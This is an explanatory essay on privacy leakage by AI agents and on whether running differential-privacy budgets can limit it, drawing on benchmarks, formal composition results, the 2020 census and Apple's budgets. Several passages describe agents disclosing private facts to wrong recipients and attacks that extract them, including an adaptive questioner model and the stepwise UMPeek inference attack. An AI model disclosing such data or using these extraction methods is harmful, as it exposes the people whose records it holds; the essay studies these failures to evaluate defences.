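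The results don't exactly fit equal, independent chances of a leak. At 0.1% per task, 40 tasks would give about 4%, so leaks were probably more likely in later tasks than in the first. Five independent runs at 9.6% would give about 40%, so some facts must have leaked repeatedly while others stayed private. Neither pattern requires facts to combine, and the published examples are plainly single bad disclosures. One message disclosed a withheld $3,500 bonus to an emergency room, and another disclosed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord.

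Accumulation did matter in one respect. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 more facts that were inappropriate for the task, and kept the number of necessary facts constant, violations rose steadily. A model with more facts in memory has more that it could wrongly disclose, which is a reason to limit what it reads for each task. A cap on what it releases would not do that.

Niloofar Mireshghallah said in a December 2025 talk, *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, that leakage can go from nothing to 20% over 50 queries. The written summary of the talk credits this figure to ConfAIde, an earlier benchmark she worked on, but in the transcript she attributes it to the memory benchmark she built with Kamalika Chaudhuri, which is CIMemories. The 20% lies between the CIMemories paper's 9.6% for a single run and 25.1% for five, so it is best taken as a rough summary of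 the same repeated mistakes.

Better judgement about each disclosure can apparently prevent most of this growth. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked about 26% of the facts over 48 tasks from the same benchmark. After it was trained to judge whether a disclosure suits its context, it leaked less than 5%, without any cap.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) rejects the benchmark for a related experiment because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and a large share of its labels are missing. At least some of the missing labels are deliberate. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only if it was the same under all three simulated attitudes to privacy, which left about 56 of the 147 facts in a typical task unlabeled. Their percentages therefore describe clear-cut violations. The assistants they tested worked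 for invented people, had no tools and wrote one message per task.

Agents with tools also mishandle data within a single task, without a long history of disclosures and without anyone trying to trick them. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as preparing handover files for a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

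Adding a second agent creates more places where private data can leak. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models from 2024 on 1,000 invented scenarios, first with one agent and then with two that divided the work. It counted a leak whenever a private field appeared that the task didn't require. The final answer leaked in 43.2% of runs with one agent and 27.2% with two. But the messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and in 41.7% something leaked internally but not in the final answer.

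If the clinic's booking agent sends Lopez's whole history to a second agent that needs only her name, it has shared too much, but an outsider may not have seen any of it. El Yagoubi and colleagues likewise don't call every internal leak a breach. Attackers weren't the main cause of these leaks, since internal messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack.

In 120 scenarios, software that checked each internal message and masked unneeded fields there and in memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% without keeping a running total of disclosures. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A clinic that does keep a running total would still miss the leaks in 41.7% of runs if it counted only final answers.

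### A questioner who keeps trying

Repeated questioning becomes more dangerous when the questioner learns from the answers. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) tested this in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* with an agent that answers an insurer's questions about a hospital claim. Its instructions allowed it to share certain facts but not the patient's family medical history. A second language model played the insurer and had up to 100 turns to obtain that history, planning each question based on the conversation so far. Across 20 patients, the insurer succeeded in 65% or 75% of conversations, depending on how it planned.

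A simpler attacker that kept no memory of earlier answers also got 100 attempts at each patient, but it succeeded with only 15% of patients. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the whole difference, though the attackers also differed in how they wrote their questions. In a second setting, where the agent arranged job interviews, the simpler attacker never succeeded, while the adaptive ones succeeded in 35–55% of conversations.

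The questioner's sense of how to ask is most of what accumulates in these conversations. In one exchange, the agent first said that the records showed no family history of heart disease. The questioner then brought up new guidelines on genetic testing, and the agent mentioned a fatal heart attack on the mother's side. That sentence was a bad disclosure by itself, so a good check on it would have stopped the leak regardless of what came before.

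Das and colleagues also counted cases where an attacker correctly and confidently inferred a patient's mental health condition. One attacker did so for 70% of patients. This measure is closer to compositional leakage, but it includes patients whose condition the agent stated outright. It also includes inferences that may have needed only one clue, as when a mention of the antidepressant sertraline revealed a patient's depression. The attacker also wrongly assigned a condition to every patient who had none, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses of common diagnoses.

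These conversations offer some support for a cumulative cap. With ordinary users, the agents finished their work in two to five turns and leaked nothing. In the interview setting, the attacker that planned several steps ahead had its highest estimated chance of success per turn around turns 10 to 20, after it had worked towards the revealing question. A limit of about five turns would have had little effect on ordinary users and left this attacker much less time. It would have helped less against the attacker that planned one step at a time, whose estimated chance was highest at the start.

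### Secrets that no single source contains

Two studies isolate compositional leakage by using secrets that no single source reveals. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided the information among several agents. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has records of what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his own heart.

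The 119 scenarios include benign versions, in which the questioner must also combine answers but reaches a harmless conclusion. The questioner, a Qwen3-32B model, receives a correct plan of what to ask and whom to ask. The results therefore measure how well the agents resist a competent attempt, but not how often anyone would think of one.

Patil and colleagues compared several defences. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, and the second is the percentage of benign inferences that succeeded.

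| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Agent also knows which combinations are sensitive | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Agent also sees past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| One agent votes several times, and any objection blocks | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
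| All agents share histories and vote, and any objection blocks | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

In the first row, Qwen and Gemini failed on benign questions exactly as often as they stopped sensitive ones. The questioner often failed for ordinary reasons, so the 31% and 34% are not evidence of caution. Patil and colleagues propose two defences, one that estimates the questioner's aims and one in which all the agents vote. Both stop most sensitive inferences, and voting usually blocks fewer benign ones.

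The third row, where the model sees past questions, is the closest here to a ledger. Seeing them raised GPT-5's success against sensitive inferences from 76% to 92% and barely changed its results on benign ones. Gemini improved slightly and Qwen did worse on both, so a history seems to help only a model that can reason well about it.

A cap on the number of answers would probably do worse than GPT-5 did. The benign inferences also need several answers, so a limit low enough to protect John's secret would block many of them too. The agents had to recognise which combination was dangerous. They may not have needed to pool their histories, because with two of the three models, a single agent voting several times stopped more sensitive inferences than the group did.

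An agent can also assemble a secret from its own memory, with no attacker involved. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 invented histories that spread clues to a secret over four or five sessions. In one case, separate sessions define the code name of a repayment schedule for people behind on rent, link the user's next payment to it, and give the date. The agent must later ask a letting office to change a payment date, which it can do without mentioning the arrears.

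Three checking models had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. This rules out cases where the agent merely repeats one sensitive fact. The agent failed a case if at least two of its three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was instructed not to volunteer private facts. When it wrote the answers for agents using six different memory systems, the agents disclosed such facts in 5.9–13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the model could read all the past conversations and zero when it could read none. Seven models with 3 to 31 billion parameters all disclosed some secrets with every memory system.

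Harmless facts therefore do add up to a secret, but here the agent combines them in its memory before it discloses anything. The letting office receives the whole secret in one message, so a cap on total disclosures would have to block that first message. The table shows what happened when Yang and colleagues tried other controls on A-Mem, the memory system with the highest disclosure rate.

| Control | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
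|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking personal values in retrieved records | 0% | 5.2% |
| Replacing names and identifiers shared between records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

The filter is a second model that is given what the task permits and can delete details or block the answer. It raised the completion rate mainly because some tasks also required the agent to leave out unrelated personal information. The table shows almost no loss from replacing the shared names, but refusals rose from 7% to 14%, and answers to tasks that relied on remembered facts became less helpful. All these figures come from an agent that completed only a fifth of its tasks at baseline, and from language-model judges whose verdicts people have not systematically checked.

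Another comparison counts against budgets that add up fields. Yang and colleagues selected 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible after they replaced the shared names. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A budget that assigned a fixed amount to each of those three facts would give the same total before and after, although the memory with the original names was up to eight times as likely to produce the secret. Limiting how many records the agent reads together did prevent disclosure, but that kind of cap applies to what enters the agent's context for one task and doesn't accumulate over time.

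### The missing comparison

Single bad disclosures look like the more urgent problem for now, since they happen in routine work and don't require a secret that someone has split up in advance. But the studies can't show how much of the total harm comes from single disclosures and how much from combinations, because they use invented records, and the two that isolate composition use cases selected to allow it. Nobody knows how often such cases occur in a real clinic's records.

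There is no standard way to measure whether an agent's harmless disclosures add up. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, published the first draft of an Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy on 1 October 2026. The draft lists 25 types of risk in five domains and gives a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). The working group plans to turn it into benchmarks in 2027. In their survey of personal agents, which covers work up to November 2026, Lin and colleagues find that recent benchmarks reveal leaks at individual interfaces, such as memory or tool calls, but do not show how a private fact spreads from one interface to the next.

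The most useful experiment would run the same agent through the same long series of tasks with a cumulative cap on disclosures, with a separate check on each release but no running total, and with neither. The experimenters would tune the cap and the check so that the agent completed the same number of tasks under each, since any control can prevent leaks by stopping work.

They would then score the messages twice. One judge would read each message on its own and list the secrets it revealed, while another would do the same for everything one recipient had received. Secrets that only the second judge found would be compositional leakage. If the cap reduced those more than the separate check did, the clinic would have a reason to keep a running total. If it reduced only the secrets on the first judge's list, the clinic would probably do better to improve its checks on each message.

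Parts of a full test already exist. The simulation of AI tutors compared students' success with and without a ledger, but the secret was the solution to a problem rather than a personal record. The histories that Yang and colleagues wrote could supply the secrets, if the later tasks released the clues one at a time to the same recipient.

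## Whether every disclosure can be given a price

A running total of disclosure is only as reliable as the amounts added to it. Before each release, software needs a finite upper bound on what that release can disclose, which it can add to the total. A noisy count has such a bound. But an agent also sends exact facts, repeats facts that appear in many records, refuses requests and makes choices on people's behalf, and what each of these discloses is much harder to bound.

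### Exact answers

Suppose an assistant booking a flight for Maria Lopez has to give the airline her passport number. The airline receives that number with probability 1 if it is the one in her records, and with probability 0 if her records hold a different one. As with the evening booking, no finite ε allows this unless δ is 1. The privacy loss is infinite, so a privacy filter has to refuse the release however high its cap is, even if the assistant has disclosed nothing so far.

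The assistant could get a finite price by sometimes sending a wrong number. Suppose there are a billion possible numbers, and it sends the true one with probability p and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. The loss is then

ε = ln(p · 999,999,999 / (1 − p)).

Getting the number right 99% of the time requires an ε of about 25, which lets odds shift by a factor of 99 billion. At ε = 1, the number would be right about three times in a billion. No value in between protects the number while still giving the airline one it can rely on.

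A ledger that counts bits can record the release as about 30 bits, but as with Robb's address, that number doesn't show whether the recipient should have the fact.

The best reply is to exclude authorised exact releases from the privacy budget and govern them with rules about recipients, like those for declassification. The formal guarantee then applies only to pairs of records that agree on the exempt facts. The message to the airline is the same under both records in such a pair, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss. The bound for Profile-DP, which Lin and colleagues describe, has this form. It covers the values the assistant withholds, and holds fixed the public context and the choice of which fields to share.

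The clinic can honestly promise Lopez only a limit on what recipients learn beyond the exempt facts and whatever follows from them. Suppose its agent sends a pharmacy her exact insulin prescription, and a pharmacist who had given her a 10% chance of having diabetes now puts it at 99%. The ledger still shows zero because the prescription is exempt. If the agent later makes protected releases with a total ε of 1, they can raise the pharmacist's estimate to at most 99.6%. The budget limits only this later increase, not the rise from 10% to 99%.

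The choice of exempt fields also must not depend on what the records contain. If the agent includes an allergy field only for patients who have allergies, a letter without the field discloses that the patient has none.

### One fact in many records

Lopez's HIV status might appear in a test result, a dozen prescriptions and several letters. As with a patient's repeat visits, if a fact appears in k records, the bound on its privacy loss is kε instead of ε.

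To see why, start with the real dataset x₀ and alter the k records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets ending in x_k. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x_k) ∈ S].

This result is called group privacy. If each step also allows a δ, the later allowances grow as they pass back through the earlier factors, and the total is

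δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

For 20 records at ε = 0.1, δ becomes about 61 times larger. Lin and colleagues note that a system can avoid this growth by limiting each person's total contribution and setting the noise to match that limit, instead of converting a guarantee for single records afterwards.

Either way, somebody has to know which records reveal the fact, and some of those records may be outside Lopez's file. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an infectious disease. If Lopez infected her relatives and they infected others, deleting her record would still leave strong clues about her in theirs. Since one contagious person could in principle infect anyone, a cautious clinic would have to treat all 10,000 patients as one group. A count at ε = 0.1 would then have a privacy loss of 1,000.

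### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) lectured on a more general result that he and Daniel Kifer had published the year before, concerning the popular claim that differential privacy protects people without any assumptions about the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala consider an attacker who tries to guess a sensitive fact. They prove that for any procedure accurate enough to be useful, there is a way the data could have been generated that would leave the attacker guessing at random before seeing the output and nearly certain afterwards.

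The proof starts from the fact that a useful procedure must give clearly different outputs for at least some pairs of datasets. If the only possible datasets are one such pair, and the secret is true in one and false in the other, then the output reveals the secret.

Such a world can be realistic. Suppose an infection could have reached the town only through Lopez, and if she had it, 200 other patients caught it. The clinic publishes a count of cases with Laplace noise of scale 10. The result will be near 200 or near zero, which reveals whether she was infected. Publishing the count still uses 0.1 of the privacy budget for her record. That figure is correct under the definition of differential privacy, because removing her record changes the count by only one.

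Supporters of differential privacy can fairly answer that it promises only to limit how much a person's own record adds to what others can learn about her. That answer is convincing when the other records have nothing to do with her, as when an employer infers her illness from statistics about a drug. It is less convincing when the contents of the other records depend on her, and weakest for a personal assistant's memory, where nearly all the entries are linked because they describe the same person's life.

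### Pricing a linked fact

Pufferfish privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, puts the links into the definition. The data holder lists the secrets to protect, the alternatives that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of beliefs about how the data came about. For each such belief θ, each pair of alternative secrets s and s′ and each output o, a procedure M must satisfy

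Pr[M(Data) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = o | s′, θ].

The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, except that the data are random as well as the noise. For an observer who holds one of the listed beliefs, the odds of s against s′ can change by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose Lopez lives with her husband, who has a 90% chance of being infected if she is and a 10% chance if she isn't. The clinic publishes its count of cases with noise of scale 10, and no other patient's health depends on hers. The privacy loss is 0.1 if only her record is considered, 0.2 if the couple is treated as a group, and 0.18 under Pufferfish. When a patient's health is weakly linked to that of many others instead of strongly linked to one, the loss under Pufferfish can be much further below the loss under group privacy.

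The difficulty comes with the second release. Bai and colleagues construct procedures that disclose nothing under Pufferfish when they run once and everything when they run a few times. One of them works with as few as three patients. Suppose each patient has HIV with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and on every run the procedure tosses a coin:

- On heads, it reports whether each of the other two patients has the same status as Lopez.
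- On tails, it reports whether the number of positive patients is odd or even.

Either report alone leaves each patient's chance of being positive at exactly one half, so the Pufferfish loss for each patient's status is zero. If one run reports that the second patient differs from Lopez and the third matches her, then either Lopez and the third patient are positive, or only the second is. If another run reports an even number of positives, Lopez and the third patient must be the positive ones. The observer then knows all three results, but a ledger that added up the Pufferfish losses would still show a total of zero. It takes three runs on average to get both kinds of report.

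A differential privacy analysis would have revealed this immediately. Changing only Lopez's status makes some previously possible reports impossible, so each run has infinite privacy loss.

The sum fails because a Pufferfish bound holds only for the beliefs on the list, and the first release can leave an observer with beliefs that are not on it. A differential privacy bound holds whatever the first release showed. Listing more beliefs close to the original one doesn't fix the problem. Bai and colleagues give another procedure that has a finite loss for a whole range of similar beliefs but also reveals its secret after three runs on average.

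*Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (Zhang, Malin and colleagues, 2024) finds the same problem with secrets that nobody has recorded, such as a high risk of some disease that an insurer could infer from test results. Even if each release uses independent noise, all the releases depend on the same uncertain data, so their privacy losses don't generally add. The exact composition formula for differential privacy then gives a total that is too low, and a ledger that relies on it could let an agent exceed its privacy budget undetected.

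Composition holds again under fairly strict conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite one from Kifer and Machanavajjhala's original work, that each secret corresponds to exactly one dataset. The observer is then already certain of everything except the secret, so the only randomness left comes from the procedure itself.

Bai and colleagues work out what the procedures themselves must satisfy. Take any dataset D in which s is true. For the losses to add, there must be a fixed set of weights, summing to 1, on the datasets D₁, D₂, … in which s′ is true, such that every output o meets the condition

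ln Pr[M(D) = o] ≤ ε + Σ βᵢ · ln Pr[M(Dᵢ) = o],

where βᵢ is the weight on Dᵢ. If all the weight is on one dataset, this is the inequality from differential privacy. Bai and colleagues also prove that, once redundant conditions are removed, these conditions survive post-processing only if each of them puts all its weight on one dataset. So a data holder who wants Pufferfish losses that add up, and that stay valid when an agent reworks the output, has to build on differential privacy after all.

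Bai and colleagues also show how to do this. The clinic starts with a procedure that is differentially private for single entries. It then estimates how much Lopez's status can influence other people's entries, leaving out more of the people she affects most each time (for example, first her close family, then her friends too, then her acquaintances). These estimates form an influence curve, which the clinic uses to convert the procedure's ε into a Pufferfish ε that adds up properly. The clinic needs only an upper limit on the curve, though a loose limit means adding more noise.

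A linked fact can therefore be assigned a valid privacy loss if someone can defend a model of the links. Epidemiologists might supply such a model for infections within families. If an assistant's suggestions change what its user does next, they also change what the assistant records next. Lin and colleagues conclude that applying these theorems to that case would need a separate argument.

### Refusals

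An agent could give exact answers without counting them against a privacy budget if software checked each question against the earlier answers and refused any that would expose somebody. In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov explains how hard such a check is to get right. Suppose the agent has said that exactly one of patients 1, 2 and 3 has a diagnosis, exactly one of patients 2 and 4, and exactly one of patients 1 and 4. If patient 4 didn't have it, patients 1 and 2 both would, which contradicts the first answer. So patient 4 has the diagnosis, patients 1 and 2 don't, and patient 3 must.

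A checker could refuse any question if some possible answer would expose a patient. With yes-or-no data, it would then refuse every count, because any count might equal the size of the group and so expose everyone in it. To be useful, the checker has to look at the true answer before deciding, but then its refusals reveal information.

Shmatikov illustrates this with an example from Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to drug doses. The agent has said that three patients' doses add up to 15 milligrams, and a researcher then asks for the largest dose.

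1. If the largest dose is 6, answering is safe. The researcher can't tell whose dose it is, and the other two could have many values.
2. If the largest dose is 5, answering is not safe. Three doses of at most 5 can add up to 15 only if each of them is exactly 5.
3. The checker looks at the true answer and refuses only when answering is unsafe.
4. A researcher who gets a refusal therefore knows that all three doses are 5.

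The refusal discloses exactly what the checker was trying to hide.

A checker can also fail by ignoring what its refusals reveal. Suppose each patient has a score from 0 to 100, and the checker must stop anyone from learning a score to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two patients' scores, which reveals that both are near 0 or both are near 100. It then discloses that the second and third scores add up to 50. The second score therefore can't be near 100, so the first two scores are near 0 and the third is near 50.

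Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). A checker is simulatable if somebody who has only the past questions and answers and the new question could reproduce its decision. Its refusals then disclose nothing, since the researcher could have predicted them. In the example, three doses of 5 would be consistent with a total of 15, so a simulatable checker refuses to give the largest dose whatever the doses are. The drawback is that it refuses even when the doses are 4, 5 and 6 and the answer would have done no harm.

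The idea applies to an agent that stops when its budget runs out. A privacy filter is simulatable when the agent chooses each ε without looking at the records, but a ledger whose deductions depend on the records is not. Suppose an insurer asks for Lopez's conditions one at a time, the ledger deducts one unit for each condition disclosed, and the agent stops after five because the budget is gone. If the agent would have answered "no more" for a patient with only five conditions, the insurer now knows that Lopez has at least six. The clinic can prevent this by deducting a fixed amount for each request before the agent opens the file.

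The privacy loss from a refusal is harder to calculate when the language model itself decides whether to refuse. Suppose the model declines to discuss a patient's HIV status 90% of the time if the patient is positive and 10% of the time if the patient is negative. The privacy loss from one refusal is ln 9, or about 2.2, which is more than twice a total budget of 1. Nobody knows these percentages for a real model and a real patient, so nobody can calculate how much to deduct from the budget. A rule outside the model that blocked all questions about HIV, for every patient, would reduce the loss to zero.

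### Choices and actions

An assistant's choices can reveal a fact about its user even when no message states it, as the low-sugar dinners revealed diabetes. Suppose a booking service estimates a 10% chance that Lopez is vegetarian. Her assistant would always pick vegetarian restaurants if she is, and would pick them 30% of the time if she isn't. After one vegetarian dinner the service's estimate rises to 27%, and after four it reaches 93%, if the choices are otherwise independent.

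Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, turned this kind of inference into an attack called UMPeek. The attacker is an outside party that the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider. It sends only ordinary requests, never asks about the user, and sees only the replies and visible actions. It works like this:

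1. The attacker makes a request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant booking with no mention of diet.
2. If the agent picks a vegetarian place, the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
3. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs.
4. It switches to another task in which the hypothesis predicts a particular choice, such as ordering catering.
5. It accepts the hypothesis only if the later choices support it and none contradicts it.

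After each reply, the attacker picks the next task to settle whatever is still uncertain.

Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four sets of tasks with three memory systems, allowing up to 16 requests after the first. They scored how well the recovered facts matched what the memory had supplied. Wrong claims and missed facts both lowered the score, and a perfect score was 1. UMPeek scored 0.62, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. UMPeek's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 across the twelve combinations of tasks and memory systems.

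Choosing the requests well mattered more than making many of them. On a balanced subset of the tests, UMPeek scored 0.65, a fixed sequence of about as many requests scored 0.28, and the attack with no follow-up requests scored 0.15. Most of what the attacker learned therefore came from the series of requests. This is some of the better evidence that an agent's releases add up.

The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. Li and colleagues gave each service invented user histories and tested 20 facts they had confirmed it retained. With three requests in total, UMPeek averaged 0.50 and the next best attack averaged 0.18. When they tested 25 facts on OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant, the first reply always contained a choice that matched the fact.

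UMPeek also counts reasons that the agent states, so these scores measure more than what can be inferred from its choices. For example, Amazon's service recommended an aquarium and explained that calm aquatic settings help the user focus. A text filter could have removed that explanation, but the recommendation would have remained.

Li and colleagues tested three defences. The first checks whether each reply suits its context. After 16 follow-up requests, the attack still recovered about 65% of what it recovered with no defence. The second considers how the recipient might use the reply, and the attack still recovered about 90%. The third, the closest thing to a disclosure budget for actions, compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without any personal information, adds up the differences over the conversation, and withholds further choices once the total passes a threshold.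 It cut the average score to 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the first defence and 0.44 for the second.

A further test suggests that this result came from the comparison, not the running total. When Li and colleagues removed the running total and kept the comparison, the score rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, well within the margin of error. When they removed the comparison instead, it rose to 0.24 and the agent did its tasks worse. The benefit came from finding out which choices depended on personal information. The total is also not a valid measure of privacy loss, since no theorem connects it to what an observer can infer. At every threshold they tried, the agent either still leaked personal information or did its tasks less well than without the defence.

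An action can be assigned a valid privacy loss, ε, when software draws it at random with known probabilities. DP-MemView does this to pick one of its public views, and Lin and colleagues describe a similar result for a single action drawn from a certain kind of trained policy. A bound on this loss severely limits how useful the action can be. If the assistant picks a vegetarian restaurant 30% of the time for other users, then at ε = 1 for one dinner, it can do so at most 74% of the time for a vegetarian. At a higher rate, one of her rare non-vegetarian dinners would be too strong as evidence that she eats meat. If 16 dinners share a total ε of 1 equally, plain addition leaves each with 0.0625, and the limit falls to 32%, which is hardly better than ignoring her diet.

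An exemption is again the best reply. Lopez can tell the assistant that restaurants may know she is vegetarian, which makes her diet a fact it is authorised to disclose exactly. The budget then protects what she hasn't agreed to share. But few people could list everything their choices reveal, and some disclosures may have nothing to do with the choice itself. For example, the time a reply takes can depend on private data. Lin and colleagues note that even a system that tracks confidential values through the agent's programs excludes timing from its guarantee.

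The table sets out which releases have a valid charge under differential privacy today.

| Release | Valid charge today? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, such as a noisy count | Yes | A limit on each person's contribution, and a model of the links if records depend on one another |
| Noisy value about one person | Yes | One stored noisy copy, or a charge for every new draw; under metric privacy, weak protection between distant values |
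| Exact value | No, the loss is infinite | A rule that exempts it for a named recipient |
| Free text | Only in special designs | Writing from protected inputs, or noisy votes on each token; ordinary model output has no known ε |
| Refusal | Yes, zero if it is simulatable | A decision that uses only public information and earlier releases |
| Action | Only in special designs | A random draw with known probabilities, or a choice based only on protected outputs and public information |

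## Whether one count can cover all recipients, sessions and years

Even when software deducts the right amount for every release it processes, its total is of little use if other releases bypass it. A clinic's agent may write to hundreds of recipients over thousands of sessions, and the clinic must decide which of those releases to count together. Institutions that run privacy budgets for millions of people have already had to make this decision.

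### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau protected most of its 2020 census figures by adding noise and tracking the total privacy loss. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff collected accuracy targets from data users and then looked for the smallest privacy budget that met them, rather than starting from a fixed limit. They worked this way partly because most of the feedback concerned data quality, not confidentiality.

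The Bureau used a similar process for its first detailed release, the file that states use to redraw voting districts. The ε for that file more than quadrupled during testing.

| Stage | ε for people | ε for housing units |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data before April 2021 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration data announced in April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 |

The April figures followed more than 600 test runs, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The final privacy-loss budget totaled 19.61. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* says that most of the last increase went to counts of total population and of race by ethnicity, for areas larger than a block.

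The Census Bureau measured its privacy budget in ρ, the unit of zCDP, and split it among areas of different sizes. The part of the redistricting file that counts people had a ρ of 2.56. *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) reports that census blocks, the smallest areas, received about 4% of that. In the more detailed file that Cumings-Menon and colleagues describe, blocks received only 0.2% of the budget for counts of people, and states received 26%. Yet about 86% of that file's 7.5 billion statistics describe blocks, according to the Bureau.

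The Bureau could give blocks so little of the budget because the software works from the top down and makes the figures for small areas add up to the more accurate figures for larger ones. The software also made the detailed file match the redistricting file. Reusing published results used no further budget, but the earlier settings limited how much the Bureau could improve some of the later tables. The errors were still often small. On average, the number of households headed by a same-sex married couple was off by about 8 per state and by 1.6 per census tract, an area of a few thousand people.

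Taken at face value, an ε of 19.61 lets an observer's odds shift by a factor of about 330 million. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this comes from converting the original zCDP guarantee into a single ε at a δ of one in ten billion. For an attacker who tests which of two values a person's record holds and accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the zCDP guarantee is as strict as a pure ε of 4.25, which limits the attacker's success rate to at most 70%. The published pair of ε and δ would allow nearly 100%.

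The 70% applies to one file, but the overall protection depends on the combined ρ of all the releases, as the Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) explains. It also reports that a new proof halved the ρ of a third file, on detailed racial and ethnic groups, from 19.776 to 9.888 a year after the file came out. The three files' counts of people have ρ values of 2.56, 4.96 and 9.89, which add up to 17.4. The simple conversion formula gives an ε of about 18 for the first file and about 57 for the sum. At an ε of 57, the same attacker could succeed more than 99.9% of the time without violating the guarantee. Confidence in the protection therefore has to rest largely on tests such as the simulated attacks the Bureau ran on its own output.

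Critics argued that the budget made the data too inaccurate or protected privacy too little. Alabama sued in 2021 to keep noise out of the redistricting data, claiming it would make the numbers inaccurate, and a federal court rejected the request. In a news report carried by the television station WCNC, the historian Steven Ruggles complained that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the system's aim but found that it had substantially delayed the data, reduced how much the Bureau could publish and impaired the quality of some of the data.

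The government ended the experiment in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbade the Census Bureau to add noise to any new statistical product. The Bureau must instead publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the data, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, said in the same article that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork expects less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection or both.

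The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the 2020 figures will not change and that the Bureau plans to show sample data for 2030 in mid-2027. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the first batch of 2025 data from the Bureau's yearly survey of American households came out six weeks late and that the next batch had no release date.

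The order also ends the running total. Rounding and withholding figures involve no randomness, so they have no finite ε, and nobody can add the privacy loss from the 2030 tables to the 2020 total. Any operator that promises a cap for decades faces the same risk, because its successors may stop counting.

### Apple's daily budgets

Apple uses differential privacy to learn, for example, which emoji are popular. Each device adds noise to its reports before sending them. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, had to reverse-engineer the software to find out how much privacy loss (ε) it allowed. Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but one Mac could send enough reports across four features to reach a total of 16, and this budget renewed every day. By simple addition, that allows a total of 5,840 a year.

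Apple objected that it had no way to link one person's different kinds of reports, so adding them up made no sense. Even for a single kind of report, renewing the budget weakens privacy if the underlying fact stays the same. Suppose a device reports a yes-or-no habit every day by randomised response at ε = 1, so that each report is right 73% of the time. Anyone who can link a month of these reports can take the majority answer, which is right about 99.7% of the time.

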